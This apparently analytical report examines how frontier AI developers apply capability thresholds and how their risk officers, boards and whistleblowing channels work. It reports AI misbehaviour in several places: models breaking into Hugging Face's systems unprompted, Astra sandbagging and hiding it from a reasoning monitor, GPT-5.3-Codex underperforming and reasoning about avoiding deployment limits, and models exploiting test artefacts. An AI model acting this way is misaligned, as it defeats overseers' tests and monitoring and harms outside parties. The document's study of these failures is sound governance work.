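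OpenAI's own card weakens this answer. In it, the company said that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It still treated a lack of evidence of autonomy as a reason not to act, although in cybersecurity it had treated an ability as present because it could not rule it out. If it had been equally cautious about both, the disputed safeguards would have applied even on OpenAI's reading of the rule.

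The evidence about autonomy was mixed. Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks suggested that the model had little autonomy. But OpenAI thought its Cyber Range results showed better autonomy over long tasks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. As partial protection, OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use.

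Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on what the rule meant, and only OpenAI knows what it intended. The Midas Project's reading was natural, since OpenAI admitted that the text could give that impression. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. One case cannot establish a pattern, but here OpenAI resolved an ambiguity in its own favour, in a document it published with the model.

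### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

In June 2026 Anthropic found that its new models had reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also acknowledged that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. This seems hard to reconcile with the CB-2 finding, since CB-2 concerns such actors.

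A model can give a weapons team a great deal of help without crossing CB-2, because it crosses that threshold only if it can replace the team's rare specialists, and only for new weapons. If a team needs 200 specialists and a model can do the work of 80, the team still has to find 120 people with very unusual skills. A model might also speed up work on known weapons but be of little use in designing new ones.

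Nobody can tell from a test score how much of a specialist's work a model has taken over. Someone has to judge it, and the judgement gets harder as the uplift grows. Under the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4 a year earlier, the company would have had to show that Mythos 5 was sufficiently far below CB-2, which would have been difficult after admitting significant uplift.

Whether Mythos 5 crossed CB-2 had limited practical consequences, because crossing it would mainly have required Anthropic to extend the protections already required at CB-1 to more kinds of use. A mistaken "no" would therefore leave some uses unfiltered, but the existing filters would stay in place. Anthropic had already conceded the uplift, so it had a reason to consider wider filters either way. In September, it reached the same two findings for Claude Opus 5.5.

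### Astra: from a precaution to a finding

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, the highest level on its own scale, in Astra, a model still in development. It had come to that view the night before, from results only a few days old. It immediately paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

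A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either exploit unknown flaws across many hardened systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Benchmarks could no longer reliably measure Astra's ability to exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI had by then retired CVE-Bench, one of the three tests behind the High designation seven months earlier, because models had become too capable for it.

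Experiments on real software were more telling. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

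Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system also may not count as "many" systems. OpenAI could have used either point to argue for High, but it chose the stricter label. This is some evidence that it doesn't always interpret its rules to suit a release.

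Others thought the label came too late. During a cyber test, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, after the break-in, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to meet the Critical criteria, and the founder of The Midas Project agreed. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved and that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The critics' case is strongest on the second condition, because the models attacked a real company without anyone asking them to. One break-in is little evidence of what a model can do against many hardened systems, so their case is weakest on the first condition.

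The safeguards for Astra covered both misuse and the model acting on its own. This time OpenAI said explicitly that its framework required safeguards even for internal use, because Astra combined cyber ability with autonomy. For customers, it added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios reported that OpenAI warned such checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

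OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Outside testers had less success than those who had attacked the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor. Four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks itself, and says it then addressed them.

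### How often the tests settled the question

The table lists the decisions in order.

| Date | Model | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections | Precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
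| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | Finding |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Finding, after a precaution in August |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | Finding |

All of these decisions required safeguards, so the thresholds had consequences. But in five of the eight rows, the developer acted before its tests had settled whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI had still not settled the question for biology after more than a year. It wrote in September 2026 that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

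Precautions of this kind are sensible, since the alternative is to wait for proof, which might be an actual attack. They are also fairly easy to repeat once a company has built the filters, because it can reuse them on the next model. Precautions at a higher threshold are much more burdensome. Treating Astra as possibly Critical in cybersecurity forced OpenAI to stop some of its own work. Developers' incentive to conclude that a model is below a threshold is therefore strongest at the top of the scale, where the tests have to rule a capability out.

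OpenAI's biology tests for Astra show how hard it is to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At the High level, Astra passed the indicative mark on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. One of the two was a 60-question quiz on practical laboratory knowledge, with a mark of 80%. Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as correct. Counting refusals as correct is the cautious choice, but it means that Astra passed the quiz only because it refused to answer some of the questions.

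At the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, and Astra fell short on all four. They measure skills that might matter for designing a pathogen, such as predicting how a mutation changes what a protein does. OpenAI admitted that it was difficult to decide what score should count as dangerous on the three new tests, and set provisional marks based on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's best score on the protein test was 0.40, well below the provisional mark of 0.60. On the fourth test, about packaging a virus used in gene therapy, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, so it would have exceeded a mark of 0.5.

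OpenAI also retired two older tests for this threshold, whose marks had come partly from a survey of 20 experts. In one, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from groups of five. Some versions of the model worked out that each group had exactly one right answer, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw a response earn full marks for the first time on a task about evading DNA-order screening, although its reviewers were unsure that the method would work in practice.

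A low score on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, because the model may be underperforming deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model underperforming in secret. Astra was following instructions in these tests, and it did better than its predecessor on tests of whether it respects safety restrictions. But the outside evaluator Apollo Research had reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on biology and chemistry questions without any such instruction, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment.

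Developers rely on expert opinion in other areas too. OpenAI found that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity based largely on experiments that its own experts designed and interpreted. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its automated research threshold, a decision that also required judgement because it was based partly on a forecast.

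## Risk officers and safety advisory groups

Tests often don't settle whether a model is dangerous, so the decision depends on who interprets the results, who can ignore those people's advice and who can fire them. At Anthropic, two executives decide jointly. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides after taking advice from a committee, and at Google DeepMind, internal councils decide.

### Who decides at each company

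At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. Under Anthropic's current policy, the draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Sending the comments is a good rule, because directors who saw only the report would not know what the company's own experts had objected to.

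In most cases, then, the board and the Trust hear of a decision after the executives have made it. But Anthropic requires both to approve the risk report when a major reason for going ahead is that competitors' models would cause much of the harm anyway. Suppose a new model would give dangerous advice to 100 people a year, but 95 of them could get the same advice from a rival's model. Anthropic could argue that its release adds only five. Every company in a race can make this argument, and if they all do, nobody takes responsibility for the 100.

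Someone still has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the two executives who would otherwise have the final say also oversee the report. They could avoid a vote by basing their case on the strength of their safeguards rather than on this argument.

Besides approving models, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, makes sure the work has enough staff and money, settles questions of interpretation, proposes policy changes with the chief executive, and handles reports of violations. One person therefore helps write the rules, interprets and applies them, and hears complaints about how the company applied them. The advantage is that somebody understands the whole system, but an officer who misreads a rule may also be the person who later decides whether the company broke it.

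*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as a team of safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group reviews whether safeguards sufficiently reduce severe risks, but it can only recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections. Leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. In 2025 OpenAI consolidated its safety governance under the group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years.

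Google DeepMind's councils have more authority, at least on paper. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company can release a model that has reached a critical capability level to the public only after an appropriate governance body has found the case for its safety adequate. Google DeepMind has several such bodies. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, which deals with extreme risks from very capable systems, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, a senior member of the responsibility team. The word "appropriate" leaves outsiders unsure which council would decide a particular case.

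Meta and xAI named no comparable officer in the frameworks they published in 2025. xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners" for the risks it identified. This would make somebody responsible for each risk, but it would not require any one person to approve the whole model.

| Developer | Who prepares the assessment | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
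| Anthropic | Internal specialists | Colleagues comment, but no group makes a formal recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its authority over executives; the board and the Trust must approve if the case rests heavily on competitors' risks | The board and the Trust |
| OpenAI | Specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | The board |
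| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Internal evaluation and safety staff | The same staff, who propose a response | An internal governance body, such as a safety council | The framework names nobody | Government authorities, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk |

### Who has held the posts

GovAI notes that Anthropic promised in its first policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Sam McCandlish held the post for the first year, and Jared Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024. Both co-founded the company and worked on the 2020 research that showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. Kaplan remained Anthropic's chief science officer after taking the post.

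The combination seems to have lasted. In 2026 the commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, listed the chief science officer, along with the chief executive, the board and the Trust, as able to veto a big advance in capabilities. He thought these veto points were among the few parts of the new policy that mattered. But he pointed out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the policy ultimately relies on trust in the company.

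There is a good case for giving the post to a senior scientist. Kaplan understands the models, and a chief executive would find a fellow founder much harder to ignore than a compliance manager four levels below. But a chief science officer is also partly responsible for making models more capable. When he reviews a model for danger, he is reviewing the results of work he helped to direct and may have spent months hoping would succeed.

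OpenAI has had the opposite problem of frequent turnover in its equivalent post. The company set up a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group under its 2023 framework, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI later moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to a job focused on AI reasoning, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela followed him, but left the role in 2025 to become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team.

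In December 2025 Sam Altman advertised on X for a senior preparedness lead at OpenAI and warned applicants that the job would be stressful. Fortune (2025) reported a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described the duties as leading the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and about five months later he moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

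OpenAI has had three heads of preparedness in under three years and appears to have lacked a permanent one for much of 2025. During that period it first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry, so the system could evidently reach a cautious decision without a permanent head. But a head who stays for a few months may still struggle to push back on a launch that other executives have spent a year planning.

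The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, telling The Next Web that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). According to The Next Web, neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks.

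Specialists who work beside the engineers can spot a problem sooner, and people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But a central team is better placed to notice dangers that span several subjects. A model might be only moderately good at biology and at hacking, yet dangerous because it can break into a laboratory's computers and use what it finds there. At OpenAI, Jain and the Safety Advisory Group are now responsible for assessing such combinations. About a week after the reported change, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. This early evidence is mildly reassuring, although The Next Web notes that OpenAI had not said who made that decision.

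### Independence from the chief executive

US bank regulators have detailed rules to keep risk officers independent. Under Federal Reserve rules, the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the bank must structure the officer's pay so that it does not distort their judgement. Under standards that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency adopted in 2014, the board or risk committee of a large national bank must also approve the removal of the chief risk executive. These rules are a useful yardstick for AI developers, whose published frameworks are much less specific.

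Reporting lines at AI developers mostly run to management. OpenAI's specialists report to the head of safety, and its advisory group sends recommendations to leadership. Google DeepMind's councils include executives who also run parts of the company. Anthropic does not specify in its policy whom the Responsible Scaling Officer reports to, although the officer must share risk reports with the board and the Trust. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic could easily add a direct reporting line from the officer to that committee.

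The power to stop a release varies more. Anthropic requires approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so presumably either can block a model by refusing. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. If the officer refused, a chief executive who wanted to release the model could ask the board to decide, or could replace the officer. Google DeepMind's councils can also withhold approval. OpenAI's advisory group can only advise, so its influence depends on how embarrassing or risky it would be for leadership to ignore it.

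None of these companies has described a pay scheme that would protect an officer who blocks a profitable release. Suppose OpenAI's head of preparedness, whose advertised salary is $555,000, also holds a hypothetical $5 million in equity. If cancelling a release cuts the company's value by 10%, the officer loses $500,000, or almost eleven months' pay. A founder has far more at stake. KSL gives Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion, which would make a 0.1% holding worth $1.5 billion.

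Equity gives an officer some reason for caution, because a disaster could ruin the company. But the head of preparedness in this example can lose at most $5 million, however many people a disaster harms. Equity therefore encourages officers to worry much more about dangers to the company than about dangers to everyone else.

Protection from dismissal is the weakest of the four. Anthropic promises staff protection from retaliation if they report a breach of the policy, but it sets no rule for how the Responsible Scaling Officer leaves office. Kaplan, the current officer, is one of the co-founders behind Founder LLC, which holds a majority vote on general shareholder matters, so removing him would be awkward. An ordinary employee in the post would have the same duties but far less security.

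### The three lines, and the case for internal audit

Many large companies, and banks in particular, organise their checks on risk in three lines, a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the operating teams, which create the risks and manage them day to day. The second is a risk function that sets standards and challenges the operating teams. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two lines are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of management.

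For example, engineers who build a filter to block questions about biological weapons might report that it stops 99% of harmful requests. Risk staff then ask whether 99% is enough, and pay outsiders to try requests the engineers did not think of. An internal auditor needs to know more about how organisations fool themselves than about biology, because the auditor later checks whether those tests took place, whether anyone changed the results, and whether the summary given to the board matches what the testers found.

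Suppose each of the three lines of defense misses one serious problem in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same problem 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they rely on the same data and report to the same person, they may all miss the same problems, and the rate could be as high as 20%. Adding a reviewer who shares the others' assumptions therefore achieves very little.

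Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and the damage is hard to undo once a model is in use. He also thought that frontier developers did not seem to follow established good practice in managing risk. Internal auditors could find safety procedures that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture than management does, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He considered an internal audit function an obvious first step but did not claim that it would be enough.

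Schuett also noted that audits slow people down, that management can win the auditors over, and that audits depend on auditors who can recognise bad practice. This last problem is serious in AI, because few people understand both auditing and dangerous-capability tests, and those who do can usually earn more by building models.

At all the leading developers, the research and engineering teams that build the models and many of the safeguards form the first line. The developers also have a second line, but it often overlaps with the first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has two jobs, one in each line. OpenAI's clearest second line is its Safety Advisory Group. If the specialists who assess cyber and biological risks there now sit inside product teams, some second-line work has moved into the first line, though it remains partly separate because the specialists report to the head of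 safety.

The third line, internal audit, is mostly missing, at least for catastrophic risk. Anthropic comes closest to having one. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures. The outside review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that specialists wrote the report, both executives signed it and the directors received it on time, even if the report's conclusion was wrong. Anthropic also does not promise that these reviewers will report directly to the board, and that direct reporting distinguishes internal audit from a manager's check on subordinates.

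Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have internal audit departments, as large listed companies generally do. These departments originally focused on financial controls. They could take on AI risk, but would need new staff and an explicit instruction from the board. Anthropic's move to the stock market is a natural time for it to build a department that covers both financial controls and AI risk.

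### Reporting a broken rule

Internal auditors check only a sample of what a company does, so they miss things. Staff who see a test skipped or a result softened often know about the problem months before auditors do, and they can report it if they have a safe way to do so. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described only one channel, an anonymous notice to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which was a poor choice for anyone whose complaint was about the officer.

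Anthropic has since improved this. Staff can report by name or anonymously to any of several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must investigate promptly and record what it finds. It updates the board every quarter on all reports of possible breaches, proven or not, and immediately tells the board of any proven breach that involves a material safety risk. A separate Anthropic policy from February 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are unsure and do not want to accuse a colleague.

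Anthropic's reporting channel covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's analysis of the company's policy on reporting breaches. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published at the time of the analysis. The channel appears to be open to research partners and outside testing organisations as well as employees. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside provider of reporting systems.

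Anthropic must tell the board about a serious proven breach and "may" tell the public, so outsiders who hear of no breaches cannot know whether there were none or the company kept them private. One safeguard is that Anthropic must share each final, unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who could object to what they read. Before July 2026 the requirement covered all staff with ordinary clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. The company attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

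People may also stay silent because they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise a company. Employers often ask for one in exchange for severance pay. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from them. That July, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said the company would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

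Anthropic now promises that no such clause will prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. The right to disclose the clause is as useful as the right to raise concerns, because the public can mistake former employees' silence for approval if it doesn't know they signed an agreement. OpenAI has a Raising Concerns Policy, which employees can also use to report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework. California law now requires some of these protections, so companies can no longer simply withdraw them there.

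### Breaches that came to light

Of the frontier developers, Anthropic has published the most detailed account of its own failures. In October 2024 it reviewed the first year of its policy and listed four failures. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also replaced some provisional autonomy tests named in the policy without first updating the policy, although the wording left unclear whether an update was required. The other two failures were that its testing lacked certain techniques and the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk.

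These failures are small, and a company that wanted to hide things would not have volunteered a three-day delay. The list shows that someone was checking the company's conduct against the policy. But it comes entirely from Anthropic, which chose what to count and judged how serious each item was. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Better tracking makes future breaches easier to find, but under more flexible rules, some conduct that would have been a breach no longer counts as one.

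An earlier case at OpenAI involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that was once supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. The breach happened in 2022, well over a year before the public learned of it. It was far more serious than a late test because real users had access to a model the board had not cleared.

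The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex differs from the other cases because OpenAI does not accept that it broke any rule. The cases suggest that companies disclose technical lapses fairly readily, while outsiders and former employees raise lapses that concern a release, but there are too few cases to be confident of this pattern.

### What happened at banks

Banks provide the best evidence on whether a strong risk officer makes a company safer. Many appointed chief risk officers in the years before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and the crisis showed which banks' controls had worked.

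*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, scored 72 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. The score reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected the experience of the board's risk committee and how often the committee met.

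The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

This does not prove that the officers reduced the risk. A cautious board might hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid dubious mortgages, in which case the bank would have taken less risk even without the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any difference between banks that never changes. This comparison cannot rule out that a bank became more cautious and strengthened its risk department in the same year for the same reason.

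In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. These measures reflect financial performance more than safety, and, like the research above, the study does not establish that the reporting line caused the difference.

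In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), however, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large US banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new and risky derivatives. They suggested that many of the officers saw their job as maximising returns for a given level of risk, which made complex derivatives attractive, and that traders may have watched their own risks less carefully once somebody else had that job. Researchers at an AI developer could easily make the same mistake as the traders if they assume that the Responsible Scaling Officer or the advisory group will catch whatever they miss.

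The two sets of findings are compatible if a chief risk officer's standing matters more than the title. Ellul and Yerramilli measured standing, largely through rank and pay, and a bank can appoint a chief risk officer without granting much of either. Anthropic's officer, as a founder and senior executive, would score well on their measure. OpenAI's advisory group would score badly on the measure used by Aebi and colleagues because it reports to leadership.

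The effect sizes in the bank studies do not carry over to AI. Banks suffer losses every year, so researchers can compare dozens of them over thousands of trading days. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and none has had a catastrophe. Banks also had supervisors who could inspect their books. The most important difference is that a bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when its risk officer fails, so protecting the public and protecting the share price often require the same decision. An AI developer's risk officer may have to protect the public at the shareholders' expense, and none of the bank studies measured how well risk officers do that.

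## Board and nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI's early leaders expected safety and profit to conflict, so they gave the last word to directors who owed shareholders nothing.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Developing its models required more money than it had, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. In return, Microsoft could receive up to 100 times its initial investment but got no seat on the nonprofit's board.

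The cap limited how much investors could gain if OpenAI ever became exceptionally powerful, but it did little to change their incentives before then. A hundredfold return on $1 billion is $100 billion, and the whole company was worth somewhat more than $80 billion in late 2023, so Microsoft had as much reason as any other investor to want rapid growth.

The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and, as TIME explained, had no fiduciary duty to increase its profits. They had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive even if investors lost money, and they dismissed him in November 2023.

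### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him and would announce it shortly. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese article about a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who drew on interviews with about 260 people.

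Four directors voted to dismiss Altman, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). They included Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which was ready to hire Altman's team, unless Altman returned and the board changed. The dismissal also seemed likely to destroy much of the value of the employees' equity. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return as well. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told the board about problems with Altman's management, but she was the first to sign the staff letter calling for his return, and Sutskever signed it too.

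The board agreed to reinstate Altman four days after dismissing him. Most of the directors who had voted against him left, and OpenAI began building a board that looked more like that of a fast-growing company. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook and Twitter executive, chairs the board.

More evidence about the dismissal emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, who had provided most of OpenAI's early funding, accused Altman of betraying their shared vision and wanted him removed (Fortune, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. Murati testified by video that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth.

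Toner said in a deposition that she saw OpenAI's mission as "deeply related" to safety, Courthouse News reported. Piedmont Exedra reported that a former safety employee, a director who had voted for the dismissal and a nonprofit expert each suggested in testimony that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. When asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that there were surely times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

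The jury ruled against Musk on his civil claims on 18 May 2026, but the verdict does not settle whether the directors had good reason to fire Altman. The testimony makes it harder to dismiss the directors' complaint as a misunderstanding, because two of the most senior people at the company shared that complaint.

### Why the dismissal failed

One reading of these events is that the board's power was only formal. It could remove Altman, but it could not make anyone work for his successor or make investors supply more money. A laboratory without researchers is worth very little and cannot make anyone else's AI safer. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studies such arrangements, told *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission": Altman was still there, while they and several prominent safety researchers were gone.

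The other reading is that this particular board used its power badly. 24 Канал's *Удар від своїх* recounts that the law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and found that trust had broken down, but also that the board had acted hastily and had not let Altman respond to its complaints. The firm concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. Sutskever's testimony fits this criticism rather well. If a director has had doubts for a year, the board has time to collect evidence, reassure the main investor and find a successor whom the staff would accept.

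Murati and Sutskever fit the second reading poorly, though, because they knew a great deal about the board's reasons and still signed the letter. This suggests that they feared the company's collapse more than Altman's return. A better explanation might have changed the minds of most employees, who knew little about those reasons. But even if a full explanation had persuaded half the staff to stay, OpenAI would still have lost about 385 of its 770 people, many of them to Microsoft.

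Better preparation would have helped the board, but perhaps not enough. The board needed OpenAI's staff to believe both that Altman should go and that the company would survive without him, and the first is much easier to support with evidence than the second.

Asked in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again, Toner said "of course" and that the directors had known it would be painful, Infobae reported. She also said that we are in bad shape if our hopes depend on a single person being trustworthy, and called for structures that involve more people. She is not a neutral judge of her own decision, but her argument against relying on one person holds even for someone who thinks Altman is entirely trustworthy.

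### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The failed dismissal set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors added to the pressure in late 2024, when they provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company without caps on profits. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

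The attorneys general of Delaware and California were an obstacle to OpenAI's recapitalization, because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California and both officials supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". At OpenAI, an elected official can go to court on the public's behalf, which partly fills the gap that Anthropic's general counsel had noticed in public benefit corporations.

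After pressure from both offices, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control. It completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. At closing, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft owned roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors owned the rest.

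The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, and not through its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds this stock, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors.

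The most important promise is that, on questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders. If delaying a model's release by two months would cost the company $2 billion, a director deciding whether the model is safe to release must ignore that loss.

This rule is much stricter than the balancing required of an ordinary public benefit corporation, but it has two weak points. The first is that OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security issues, so a director who classifies a launch date as a commercial matter can take money into account.

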